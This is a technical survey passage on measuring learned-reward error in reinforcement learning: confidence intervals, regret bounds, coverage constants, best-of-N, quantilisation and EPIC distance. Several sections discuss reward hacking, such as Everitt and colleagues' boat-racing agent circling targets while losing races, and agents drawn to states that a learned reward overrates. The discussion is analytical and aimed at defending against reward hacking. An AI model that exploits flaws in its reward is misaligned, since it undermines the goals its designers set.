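This formula is poor for small samples and rare errors. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, studied it for tests of language models, where the statistics are the same: each question is right or wrong, and the researcher wants the underlying rate. In simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. With no errors at all the interval shrinks to zero width, as if the rate were certainly zero. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval,

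$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

For 2 errors in 100 timesteps, the textbook interval runs from −0.7% to 4.7%, which includes impossible values. The Wilson interval runs from 0.6% to 7.0%.

The true error rate can be above zero even when a sample contains no errors. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ independent timesteps is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on $p$ of about $3/n$, at 95% confidence, so 1,000 timesteps without an error are compatible with an error rate of 0.3%. In the sample where X makes up 5% of the timesteps, 60 independent draws have about a 5% chance of missing X. The $3/n$ bound applies only to the distribution from which the sample was drawn.

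Timesteps from the same episode are not independent, because each state depends on the one before. Suppose a researcher records 100 episodes of 100 timesteps, and the agent enters X in five of them. Once in X it stays there, so L1 is wrong on 99 timesteps in each of those five episodes and on none in the others. L1 is therefore wrong on about 5% of all timesteps. Treating the 10,000 timesteps as independent gives a margin of error of 0.4 percentage points, but only the 100 episodes are independent, so the margin should be about 4 points.

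The survey statistician Leslie Kish's design effect expresses this loss of information. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the formula as

$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + \rho(\bar n - 1)$$

where $\bar n$ is the average group size, here the number of timesteps in an episode, and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same group. Dividing the number of timesteps by DEFF gives the effective sample size. In the example ρ is close to 1, so 10,000 timesteps are worth about 100. If ρ were only 0.1, they would still be worth only about 920.

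In practice nobody knows ρ beforehand, but the data contain it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a clustered standard error, which adds the products of deviations within each group $c$ to the ordinary one:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}(s_{i,c}-\bar s)(s_{j,c}-\bar s)}$$

Here $s_{i,c}$ is 1 if timestep $i$ of episode $c$ is wrong and 0 otherwise, and $\bar s$ is the overall fraction of wrong timesteps. If errors come in runs, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. Miller found a clustered standard error about three times the ordinary one on a reading test with several questions per passage. Timesteps in a control task may well be more strongly correlated than questions about a passage, since consecutive states are often nearly identical.

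This correction is reliable only with enough episodes. *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50 groups, below which the clustered standard errors tend to be too small, and Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered intervals also miss their target coverage in small samples. With few episodes, it is safer to count the episodes that contain any error. If 20 independent episodes of 1,000 timesteps contain no errors, the data are compatible with errors in up to about 14% of episodes, whereas the rule for independent timesteps would put the error rate below 0.015% of timesteps.

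Comparing two learned rewards is easier if both are tested on the same timesteps. Miller advises analysing the difference on each item instead of comparing two separate averages. Suppose two rewards are wrong on 5% and 7% of 1,000 independent timesteps. If we treat the results as separate samples, the difference is 2 percentage points with a margin of error of 2.1, so it could be chance. If we pair the results by timestep and the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the margin falls to about 1.5, and the first reward is probably better on that distribution.

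### Counting matched actions

When the true reward is unknown, researchers can still measure how often the learner acts like the expert. Arora and Doshi describe one such measure, learned behaviour accuracy, as the percentage of demonstrated state-action pairs on which the two policies match. *Hybrid-AIRL* (Silue, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues, 2026) uses state-level action alignment, the percentage of visited states in which the learned policy chooses the expert's action. The researchers introduced it for two-player poker, where their data came from people playing online and included no true reward per timestep. Their method, which adds direct imitation of the expert to an existing adversarial algorithm, reached higher agreement than the original algorithm and did so sooner.

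A policy can match the expert on almost every timestep and still do badly. In the four-state world, A is the only state with a choice, so an agent trained on L1 would match the expert on 99 of the expert's first 100 timesteps and still have the largest possible regret. Arora and Doshi make the same objection, that a difference in one state may decide whether the task succeeds. Disagreement can also be harmless, if two actions are equally good. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) reports matching actions in 94% of the states of a 16 × 16 grid, so the policies differ in about 15 states. Whether those differences matter depends on where the states are and how much worse the learned policy's actions are there.

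A policy can also match the expert's actions without a useful reward, as Silue and colleagues found at the extreme setting of their method. When the policy learned only by imitation, the reward-learning part received no meaningful signal and performance suffered. For tasks with a known reward, they could also train the learned reward to minimise its squared error on the expert's state-action pairs. In MountainCar, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, a moderate amount of this supervision improved the learned reward, but using it alone made the results worse. A likely reason is that MountainCar's built-in reward is −1 on every timestep until the car arrives, so a constant fits the expert's data almost perfectly but gives a new agent no guidance.

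### Cut-offs for high-cost areas

For many tasks, the exact cost matters less than whether the learned reward identifies the states to avoid. A cut-off on the true cost divides states into high-cost and low-cost. Precision is the share of the states flagged by the learned reward that really are high-cost, and recall is the share of high-cost states that it flags. Unlike the error as a fraction of all timesteps, neither measure improves just because the sample contains thousands of easy, low-cost states.

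Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, used this approach for a robot arm that should not pass over a laptop. They counted a location as high-cost if the true feature was at least 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and summarised precision and recall over all possible cut-offs on the learned feature. They also reported mean squared error and rank correlation. The measures gave conflicting results for FERL, an earlier method, when people taught it by moving objects instead of the robot. It failed to learn the feature's values, but the precision-recall and rank measures showed that it had found small areas of high cost directly over the laptop. Two of the newer models marked a high-cost area much wider than the true one, which would make a robot take unnecessary detours.

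In *FOUNDER*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) classified whole trajectories as good or bad. They averaged the learned reward over each trajectory, used a clustering algorithm to set the cut-off, and took the correct labels from the true reward. Over seven simulated control tasks, their reward had a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.47, so every trajectory it classed as good was good, but it missed more than half of the good ones. A competing reward had a precision of 0.61, a recall of 0.69 and a slightly better combined score. Wang and colleagues argue that precision matters more, because an agent will seek out bad behaviour that the reward wrongly scores as good. However, averaging over a trajectory hides errors at individual timesteps that cancel out.

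The fraction-of-timesteps error treats costs that are too high and too low alike, because it discards the sign. If L1 had a cost of 3 in X instead of −1, its error would still be 2 and its fraction would be the same in every sample, but the agent would follow the expert. *TRUER* (2026) shows that errors can be mostly of one kind even when overall accuracy is high. It examines language models that train on mathematics problems with a reward for agreeing with the most common answer. The reward's overall accuracy stays high because wrong answers outside the majority correctly receive zero, but in the last stretch of training, 82% of the remaining errors were rewards for wrong answers.

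## How much can a policy lose when the reward is wrong by a given amount?

If a learned reward is nearly right in every state, the agent can't lose much by training on it. The loss can be larger if the reward is nearly right in most states but badly wrong in a few, because training may lead the agent to those few. The loss then depends on how much time the agent spends there, which an error measured on another agent's timesteps doesn't take into account.

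### When the error is small everywhere

Suppose the learned reward $\hat r$ differs from the true reward $r$ by at most $e$ at every state and action. Write $J(\pi,r)$ for the expected return of policy π under reward $r$, $\pi^*$ for the best policy under the true reward and $\hat\pi$ for the best policy under the learned one. Adding and subtracting the learned returns splits the regret into three brackets:

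$$J(\pi^*,r)-J(\hat\pi,r)=\big[J(\pi^*,r)-J(\pi^*,\hat r)\big]+\big[J(\pi^*,\hat r)-J(\hat\pi,\hat r)\big]+\big[J(\hat\pi,\hat r)-J(\hat\pi,r)\big]$$

The middle bracket can't be positive, because no policy has a higher learned return than $\hat\pi$. Each outer bracket scores a single policy under two rewards that differ by at most $e$ per step, so it is at most $e + \gamma e + \gamma^2 e + \dots = e/(1-\gamma)$. Therefore

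$$\text{regret} \le \frac{2e}{1-\gamma}$$

If training stops early and leaves $\hat\pi$ short of the best learned return by some amount, that amount is added to the bound.

With $e = 0.01$, the bound is 0.2 at γ = 0.9 and 2 at γ = 0.99. Returns also grow with γ, so a simpler measure is regret per timestep, which is regret multiplied by 1 − γ and is at most $2e$ for any discount factor. No smaller multiple of $e$ works in general. If two absorbing states have true rewards of 0.5 + $e$ and 0.5 − $e$, and the learned reward is 0.5 in both, an agent that happens to choose the worse one loses $2e$ on every timestep it spends there.

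The bound can also be far too pessimistic. The shaped cost in the four-state world differs from the true cost by up to 19, which gives a bound of 380 on a regret that is actually zero. Since shaping and positive scaling leave the trained policy unchanged, one may apply the bound to whichever equivalent version of the learned reward is closest to the true one. (Gleave and colleagues' EPIC distance removes both before comparing, and has its own regret bound.)

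Errors in a value function, an estimate of the long-run return from each state, are more dangerous than errors in a reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) proves Singh and Yee's 1994 theorem that acting greedily on values wrong by at most ε causes a loss of at most 2γε/(1 − γ). In the survey's example, a 1% error in the values can cause a loss of up to 198%. A reward error of $e$ can produce a value error of $e/(1-\gamma)$, so applying the theorem to that value error would give a bound 99 times the direct one at γ = 0.99. The direct bound is smaller because it assumes that the agent finds the best policy for the learned reward, leaving only the error in the reward.

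Limiting the error in every state is a strict requirement. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, studied reward hacking, where an agent scores well on a stand-in reward and badly on the true one. They found that in many realistic cases the two rewards can differ by arbitrarily large amounts in certain states. Rewards for reaching an exact goal have a smaller version of the same problem. Suppose the true reward is 1 at a position of 1 metre and 0 everywhere else, and the learned reward is 1 at 0.999 metres instead. The largest error is then 1, and an agent that stops at 0.999 metres gets no true reward, although the learned goal is only a millimetre off.

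### Overrated and underrated states

The derivation doesn't need the error to be small everywhere. For rewards that depend only on the state, writing the outer brackets with occupancies gives

$$(1-\gamma)\cdot\text{regret} \le \sum_s d_{\pi^*}(s)\big(r(s)-\hat r(s)\big) + \sum_s d_{\hat\pi}(s)\big(\hat r(s)-r(s)\big)$$

An agent can therefore lose return only if the learned reward underrates states that the best policy visits or overrates states that the trained policy visits. Underrating a state that the best policy never enters does no harm.

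This explains why a learned cost of 3 in X is harmless while a learned cost of −1 is not, although both have the same fraction-of-timesteps error. With a cost of 3, both sums and the regret are zero. With a cost of −1, the second sum is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 per timestep, or 18 in total, and the actual regret is 8.1.

It is therefore usually safer to guess low when the data don't settle a state's reward. Wang and colleagues' preference for precision over recall follows the same logic. Guessing low is harmful if the best policy needs that state, which is hard to check without knowing the best policy.

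One way round this is to compare the agent with a known policy instead of $\pi^*$. The derivation used only one fact about $\pi^*$, that its learned return is no higher than that of $\hat\pi$. This is true of every policy, including a human expert's. So if the learned reward doesn't underrate the expert's states on average, and doesn't overrate the agent's, the agent does at least as well as the expert. Both conditions concern behaviour that researchers can sample and label. A learner could try to meet them by raising the reward where the expert goes and lowering it where the agent goes, which is roughly what Finn and colleagues' method does. But each correction changes the agent's best policy, so researchers have to measure the overrating again on the states the new policy visits.

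### When a few timesteps are badly wrong

A fraction-of-timesteps error allows some large errors, so a bound based on it needs to limit how often the policies run into them. Suppose that at a fraction $1-f$ of the timesteps drawn from the coverage distribution $D$ the error is at most $e$, and that at the rest it is at most $B$. Let $C$ be the coverage constant, the largest factor by which either policy visits any state more often than $D$ does:

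$$d_\pi(s) \le C\,D(s) \quad\text{for every state } s$$

The bad states make up $f$ of the sample, so they take up at most $Cf$ of either policy's time. The average error along either policy is then at most $e + CfB$. Both policies contribute, as before, so

$$(1-\gamma)\cdot\text{regret} \le 2\,(e + C f B)$$

The coverage constant makes an enormous difference. With $e = 0.01$ and $B = 1$, the bound on regret per timestep is:

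| | C = 1 | C = 10 | C = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of timesteps wrong | 0.04 | 0.22 | 1.02 |
| 0.1% of timesteps wrong | 0.022 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

If true rewards span a range of 1, no policy can lose more than 1 per timestep, so a bound of 1.02 is uninformative. An accuracy of 99% can therefore mean a nearly perfect agent or provide no guarantee about the agent's performance.

In the four-state world, suppose the sample comes from a policy that takes the expert's route 17 times in 18 and otherwise enters X. X then makes up 5% of the discounted timesteps. The agent trained on L1 spends 90% of its time in X, so $C$ = 0.9/0.05 = 18. With $e = 0$, $f = 0.05$ and $B = 2$, the bound is 3.6 per timestep, while the actual regret is 0.81. Clipping the learned cost to the true range of 0 to 1 would halve $B$, but the agent would still enter X, because a cost of 0 there gives that route a lower learned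 cost than the expert's.

Sampling X less often doesn't help either. If X made up 0.5% of the sample, $f$ would fall tenfold and $C$ would rise tenfold, to 180. The product $Cf$ would stay at 0.9, which is the share of its own time that the agent spends in X. In general, $Cf$ is an upper limit on the fraction-of-timesteps error measured on the policy's own timesteps. That error is the one we want to know, but nobody can measure it before training, so a guarantee given in advance needs a $C$ large enough for every policy that training might produce.

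Sampling all $N$ states equally often gives limited protection, because $C$ can still be as large as $N$. If the learned reward is wrong in a single state, that state makes up only $1/N$ of the sample, but an agent that can stay there can encounter the error at every step, however large $N$ is. Equal sampling protects much better in environments where chance largely decides the next state, because no policy can stay in one state for long.

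The mean squared error leads to a bound with a milder measure of coverage. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error along a policy is at most

$$\sqrt{\bar C\cdot\text{MSE}},\qquad \bar C=\sum_s \frac{d_\pi(s)^2}{D(s)}$$

$\bar C$ is the ratio $d_\pi(s)/D(s)$ averaged over the policy's own timesteps, so it never exceeds the maximum ratio $C$. For the agent trained on L1, $\bar C$ is 16.3 and the mean squared error on the sample is 0.2, so the bound on the average error is $\sqrt{16.3 \times 0.2} \approx 1.81$. The true average error is 1.8.

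Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, prove a bound of this kind for tasks with a single decision, such as choosing a response to a prompt. They first subtract from the errors their average over the responses to the same prompt, since an error shared by all the responses can't change which one looks best. If the agent then picks the response with the highest learned reward,

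$$\text{regret} \le 2\sqrt{C-1}\cdot\text{root-mean-square error}$$

In this setting, $C$ depends on the rarest response that the learner might rank first for each prompt. It is 1 divided by that response's probability in the data, averaged over prompts. If that probability is 5% for every prompt, $C$ is 20, and a root-mean-square error of 0.05 allows a regret of up to 0.44.

One might hope that a cleverer way of using the reward would remove the dependence on coverage. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, show that it can't. For any method of choosing responses, and any achievable coverage value $C$ of at least 16, they construct a case where the regret against a policy with coverage no worse than $C$ is at least

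$$\tfrac14\sqrt{C\cdot\text{MSE}}$$

With $C$ = 100 and a root-mean-square error of 0.1, the worst-case loss is at least 0.25. The loss may be smaller in practice, but no proof that uses only the average error and the coverage can guarantee that.

### Why training raises the coverage constant

Training favours behaviour with a high learned return. Some of that behaviour is good and some is overrated, and the agent can't distinguish the two using the learned reward. The more the policy is optimised, the more time the agent spends on the behaviour rated highest, even if that behaviour was rare in the data.

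Best-of-N sampling shows this most clearly, because a single number controls how hard the search is. The method draws $N$ candidates from a base policy and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. No candidate can become more than $N$ times as likely as it was under the base policy, so $N$ is a ceiling on $C$. In the four-state world, with the sampling policy above as the base and L1 as the reward, the method enters X unless all $N$ candidates take the expert's route:

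| Candidates | Chance of entering X | C | Total cost under L1 | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 1 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 44% | 7.8 | −2.4 | 3.5 |
| 50 | 94% | 17.0 | −7.4 | 7.6 |
| 100 | 99.7% | 17.9 | −8.0 | 8.1 |

The policy improves steadily when measured by the learned cost, but its regret rises from almost zero to the largest possible value. The learned reward and its error on the sample stay the same throughout.

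In this example the good route is common, so searching can only do harm. Usually the base policy isn't that good, and some search pays. Huang and colleagues prove that, with constants and logarithms left out, the regret of best-of-N is at most of the order of

$$\frac{C}{N} + \sqrt{N\cdot\text{MSE}}$$

where $C$ now measures how well the base policy covers a good policy. More candidates make it likelier that the batch includes a good response, which shrinks the fraction $C/N$, but they also make it likelier that the batch includes a bad response with a mistakenly high reward. In an experiment on school mathematics problems, accuracy first rose with $N$ and then fell, while the learned reward stayed high. The best $N$ depends on the size of the error and on the prompt, so in practice it may be impossible to know when to stop.

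Reinforcement learning has no $N$, but its effect is similar. Each update makes actions with a high learned return more likely, so over many updates an action that was very rare in the data can become the agent's usual choice.

### Keeping the agent close to the data

If a large $C$ is the problem, an obvious remedy is to make the agent pay for it. Lee and colleagues analyse a pessimistic rule, which chooses the policy with the highest value of

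$$\text{learned reward} - \text{root-mean-square error}\times\sqrt{C(\pi)-1}$$

where $C(\pi)$ is the coverage of the policy under consideration. The penalty is at least as large as the amount by which the learned reward can overrate that policy, so overrating can't make a bad policy look best. The only coverage left in the regret bound is that of the best policy, which may be far smaller than the coverage of every policy the learner might choose.

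The idea applies to the four-state world if $\bar C$ replaces $C(\pi)$. Under L1, the route into X earns a learned reward of 0.80 per timestep and the expert's route earns −0.19. The penalties are 1.75 and 0.10, so the scores become −0.95 and −0.29, and the expert's route now ranks higher. The pessimistic rule selects the right route because X was rare in the data, even without information about which state's reward is wrong. But it requires a good estimate of the size of the error and the probabilities of the policy that produced the data. Lee and colleagues warn that both may be hard to get.

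Laidlaw and colleagues use correlation to describe the error. They assume that the learned reward has a correlation of $\rho$ with the true reward over the states and actions of a base policy, and place no limit on the errors in states that the base policy never visits. The guarantee can be derived by splitting the learned reward into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder uncorrelated with it. If Δ is the gain over the base policy per timestep, in standard deviations of the reward concerned, then

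$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(\Delta_{\text{learned}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\Big),\qquad \chi^2=\bar C-1$$

The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the agent's occupancy has moved from that of the base policy. On the sample with 5% of timesteps in X, L1 correlates at 0.52 with the true cost. The agent trained on L1 appears to gain 2.0 standard deviations, but the inequality subtracts 3.3, so it doesn't guarantee any improvement.

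To use this in training, Laidlaw and colleagues subtract from the learned reward a penalty on the divergence. According to *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on their work, the penalty's weight is the standard deviation of the learned reward times $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, so a less reliable reward keeps the agent closer to the base policy. The usual penalty in language-model training compares the probabilities of actions and ignores which states they lead to. The two penalties would be very different in the four-state world, since changing a single action in A changes where the agent spends 90% of its time. Laidlaw and colleagues found that penalising divergence in occupancy gave higher true reward in all of their test environments, which included traffic control and blood-glucose regulation. However, an agent that stays near the base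 policy can't improve on it by much.

### How large an error the best route can survive

The bounds so far grow smoothly with the error, but regret often doesn't. In the four-state world, regret jumps from 0 to 8.1 once the learned cost in X falls below 0.1, and stays at 8.1 however much further that cost falls.

The switch comes at 0.1 because the two routes differ by 8.1 in true cost. An agent that goes to X spends the equivalent of 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9 undiscounted timesteps there, so each unit of error that lowers the learned cost of X lowers the route's total by 9. Closing the gap takes an error of 8.1/9 = 0.9, which reduces the learned cost of X from 1 to 0.1.

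The same reasoning gives a threshold for any finite environment. Let Δ now be the gap in true return between the best policy and the next best, counting only policies that always take the same action in the same state. A policy of this kind that isn't optimal must lose at least Δ. If the regret bound is below Δ, the regret must therefore be zero:

$$\frac{2e}{1-\gamma} < \Delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \text{regret} = 0$$

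In the four-state world this guarantees the expert's route for any error below 0.405 in every state. The exact limit is 0.45, since both routes start in A and an error there can't favour either one. For a fraction-of-timesteps error, the condition becomes

$$f < \frac{(1-\gamma)\Delta/2 - e}{C\,B}$$

which is 1.1% in the example with $C$ = 18, $B$ = 2 and $e$ = 0. A cut-off such as 5% or 1% has no meaning of its own. The safe fraction depends on the gap, the coverage constant and the largest error, and the gap is unknown whenever the true cost is.

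In a large environment, the next-best policy often differs from the best one in a single, rarely visited state, so Δ is tiny and zero regret is an unrealistic goal. Falling short of it may not matter. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) considers noisy estimates of the value of each action. When an action is much worse than the best one, noise rarely hides the difference, and when it is only slightly worse, choosing it loses little. Most of the loss comes from actions that are worse than the best one by about the size of the noise. The exception is a region of states whose values are all overestimated, where errors can add up and make even a much worse action look best, as happens with X.

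Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, turn the gap into a rate for rewards learned from comparisons. They assume that states with a small gap between the best and next-best action are rare, with a number α between 0 and 1 that is higher the rarer they are. Up to a constant, the regret is then at most

$$\text{MSE}^{\,1/(3-2\alpha)}$$

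Ignoring the constant, with a mean squared error of 0.001 the policy can lose 0.1 with no assumption about gaps, 0.03 at α = 0.5, and close to 0.001 as α approaches 1. The same reward error can therefore lead to very different losses in two tasks, depending on how clear-cut the right decisions are. The result covers single decisions, where the agent cannot settle into a state whose learned reward is too high.

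### Reward errors summed over time

Some agents learn a model of their environment as well as a reward, and plan by imagining what would happen. Talvitie (2018), in *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, studies a simple planner of this type. For each available action it simulates many futures of $T$ steps, choosing the later actions by a fixed rollout policy, and then takes the action with the highest average return. If the model of the environment is perfect, the error in the estimated values is at most

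$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,|r(s_t,a_t)-\hat r(s_t,a_t)|\,\big]$$

where the expectation is over the states and actions that the rollout policy reaches at step $t$. This needs no limit on the error in any particular state, and it lets the error vary along the way. A mistake 20 steps into a simulation counts for about an eighth of a mistake at the start when γ = 0.9.

Talvitie bounds the lost return by multiplying the value error by 4/(1 − γ) and adding a term for weaknesses in the planner, such as a poor rollout policy. If the average reward error is 0.01 at every step and γ = 0.9, the value error is at most 0.1 and the lost return is at most 4, plus the extra term. The uniform bound for the same error was 0.2. Most of the increase arises because the planner acts greedily on approximate values at every step instead of finding the best policy for the learned reward.

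An imperfect model of the environment adds a separate term to the bound. This term treats every wrongly predicted state as if its reward were as wrong as possible, which Talvitie argues is too harsh. In Talvitie's example, a ship in a small video game fires at targets, earning 20 for a bullseye and 10 for any other hit. The model can't predict explosions correctly and produces images that never occur in the game. A reward function that is perfect on every real image may still assign any value to these impossible images, and plans based on those values can fail badly. But if the reward function assigns 20 to the garbled image of a bullseye, the plan is fine.

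Talvitie's tighter bound therefore compares the true reward in the real state with the learned reward in the state the model imagines after the same actions. It holds when the real environment is deterministic and the rollout policy's actions don't depend on the state, as with a random policy. Comparing the true and learned rewards in every reachable state can still miss errors that matter for a planning agent, because the agent also uses the learned reward in imagined states that don't exist in the real environment.

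### When a few rewards are corrupt

The closest theory comes to a fraction-of-timesteps threshold is a limit on how many states have a wrong reward, with no limit on the size of each error. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues study agents that observe a reward between 0 and 1 in each state, where the observed reward may differ from the true one. They rejected the assumption that the two never differ by more than a small amount, because all their motivating examples violate it. In one example, an agent in a boat-racing game found it could score highly by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, while losing every race.

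Without assumptions about the true reward or how it is corrupted, no agent can learn to do well in every case. For every true reward $r$, some pattern of corruption makes it look identical to the opposite reward, $1 - r$. An agent that can't tell them apart must behave the same way under both, so whatever it gains under one it loses under the other. Everitt and colleagues prove that any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst agent.

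They then assume that at most $q$ states are corrupt, and make the environment as forgiving as they can. The agent can reach every state and stay in any of them, and high rewards are common: at least half of the states that might be corrupt have a true reward of at least 0.5, at least 90% have one of at least 0.1, and so on. Even so, with as few as two corrupt states, an agent that maximises the observed reward can have a long-run regret per timestep of

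$$1 - \frac{1}{\text{number of states that might be corrupt}}$$

With 100 such states, 2% are corrupt and the regret is 0.99. With 10,000, 0.02% are corrupt and the regret is 0.9999, so the guarantee gets slightly worse even though a smaller fraction of states is corrupt. The agent ends up in the one state where the observed reward is 1 and the true reward is close to 0. An agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one does just as badly, because nothing it observes shows which states are corrupt.

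Limiting the number of corrupt states helps when a majority vote is possible or when the agent doesn't have to reach the best state.

### Choosing at random among the good options

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed quantilisation as an alternative to maximising. A quantiliser starts from a base distribution over actions, such as what a person might do, ranks the actions by the learned reward, and picks at random from, say, the top 10%. No action becomes more than 10 times as likely as under the base distribution, so the coverage constant is at most 10. According to MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), Taylor proves that the expected cost is then at most 10 times that of following the base distribution, or 100 times for the top 1%, and that no strategy with the same cost limit does better.

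The four-state world reaches that limit exactly. The base policy enters X one time in 18 (5.6%) and has a regret of 0.45. Those choices rank highest under L1, so a quantiliser that samples from the top 10% enters X 56% of the time. Its regret is 4.5, which is lower than the 8.1 of full optimisation but ten times the base policy's. Quantilisation limits the harm a bad reward can do, but it gives no way to determine whether optimising is better than keeping the base policy.

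Everitt and colleagues apply the idea to corrupt rewards. Their agent visits every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least some threshold $h$, and stays there. In the worst case, all $q$ corrupt states are among the candidates and are truly worth 0, while the others are worth $h$. Raising $h$ improves the honest candidates but leaves fewer of them, so the corrupt ones become a larger share. In an environment with $N$ states as forgiving as the one above, the best threshold is $1-\sqrt{q/N}$, and the regret per timestep is at most

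$$1-\left(1-\sqrt{\frac{q}{N}}\right)^2$$

That is 0.06 if 0.1% of states are corrupt, 0.19 if 1% are, and 0.53 if 10% are. The maximising agent could lose almost everything in the same environments. This guarantee depends only on the fraction of corrupt states, with no coverage constant. It is possible because the random choice spreads the agent's time over many states and the environment has many good ones.

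How well randomness limits the loss can depend on whether the agent randomises over actions or states. Everitt and colleagues describe a case with one uncorrupted, high-reward state and one corrupt state. One action leads to the uncorrupted state and many lead to the corrupt one. An agent that usually takes the best-looking action but sometimes a random one spends nearly all its time in the corrupt state. So does an agent that chooses actions with probabilities that rise with how good they look. A quantiliser that chooses randomly between the two states spends half its time in each.

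The guarantee becomes much weaker if the agent can't stay in one place. Everitt and colleagues extend it to agents that move around. Their version has the agent choose among policies that get their reward from separate sets of states. If these policies spend most of their time travelling between rewarding states, the threshold must be low and the bound is poor. The general agent would also have to estimate the value of every possible policy, which its designers call unsuitable for practical use.

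Quantilising separately at each step weakens the limit on the coverage constant. An agent that picks from the top half of its actions ten times in a row can make one particular sequence 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely as under the base distribution, which almost removes the limit. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. Quantilising once over whole plans avoids the multiplication but requires a sensible base distribution over plans.

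*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilisation to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random pick is very likely safe, even if no individual apple can be trusted. The paper also raises the practical difficulty of estimating the expected error and choosing an acceptable level of risk. Picking from the top 1% of options instead of the top 10% allows more improvement but also ten times the harm, and the right choice depends on how many of the highly rated options are harmful.

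## How do EPIC and DARD compare rewards without training a policy?

In the four-state world, the bound based on the largest error allowed a regret of 380 for the shaped cost, although an agent trained on that cost takes the best route. A more useful measure would ignore shaping and scale. Gleave and colleagues introduced one in 2020, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison distance, or EPIC. EPIC puts each reward into a canonical form, which is the same for every shaped version of that reward, and then measures how closely the two canonical rewards correlate over a sample of transitions. Comparing the rewards without training an agent saves time. It also avoids the problem that when an agent trained on a learned reward does badly, the fault may lie in the reward or in the training.

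### Removing the shaping

The user chooses a coverage distribution over transitions, a distribution over states and a distribution over actions. The canonical form of a reward $R$ is

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are independent draws from the state distribution and $A$ is a draw from the action distribution. The three extra terms are averages: the reward for leaving $s'$, the reward for leaving $s$, and the reward for any transition at all.

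Shaping changes all four terms, and the changes cancel. In the table below, $m$ is the average potential. The last two columns show a worked example, the move from A to X in the four-state world. The four states are equally likely and the potentials are the same as before, so $m$ = 12.5.

| Term | Added by shaping | True cost | Shaped cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the transition | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | 1 | −18 |
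| Plus γ × average cost of leaving s′ | γ²m − γΦ(s′) | 0.9 | 20.025 |
| Minus average cost of leaving s | Φ(s) − γm | −1 | −2.25 |
| Minus γ × average cost of any transition | γm − γ²m | −0.675 | 0.45 |
| Canonical cost | 0 | 0.225 | 0.225 |

The two costs of this move differed by 19, and their canonical forms are identical.

Scale remains. To remove it, the last step takes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over transitions from the coverage distribution, and converts it to a distance:

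$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling are at distance 0, uncorrelated rewards at about 0.71, and exact opposites at 1.

In a large environment, both steps use samples. Gleave and colleagues drew 32,768 transitions for the correlation and 32,768 state-action pairs for the averages, which takes about a billion evaluations of each reward. A much smaller sample is often enough. On a simple task, 25 comparisons with 4,096 of each took 17 seconds and gave 95% confidence intervals no wider than 0.023. Training policies on the same rewards would have taken about four hours.

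EPIC is a pseudometric, so it is symmetric, obeys the triangle inequality, and can be zero between two different rewards. The triangle inequality is useful when the true reward is hard to query. If a stand-in that is easier to query lies within 0.05 of the true reward, a learned reward at distance 0.1 from the stand-in is at most 0.15 from the true reward. Where there is no true reward, Gleave and colleagues suggest clustering rewards from different methods and trusting the larger clusters. Agreement seems like fairly weak evidence if the methods learned from the same data, since gaps in that data may lead them to the same errors.

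### What the distance guarantees

Let $K$ be a number such that, at every timestep, neither optimal policy is more than $K$ times as likely to make any given transition as the coverage distribution is to produce it. (The coverage constant $C$ compared shares of time over a whole run, so $K$ is a stricter version of it.) Gleave and colleagues prove that training on the learned reward $\hat r$ instead of the true reward $r$ costs at most

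$$\text{regret} \le \frac{16\,K\,\lVert r\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(r,\hat r)$$

where $\lVert r\rVert_2$ is the root-mean-square size of the true reward.

The factor of 16 is the product 2 × 2 × 4. When both canonical rewards are rescaled to a root-mean-square size of 1, regret under the rescaled true reward is at most $2K/(1-\gamma)$ times the mean absolute difference between the two rescaled rewards, by an argument like the one for small errors everywhere. That difference is at most the root-mean-square difference, which is twice the EPIC distance. Undoing the rescaling multiplies the regret by the size of the canonical true reward, which is at most $4\lVert r\rVert_2$ because the canonical form is a sum of four terms, each no larger than the original reward.

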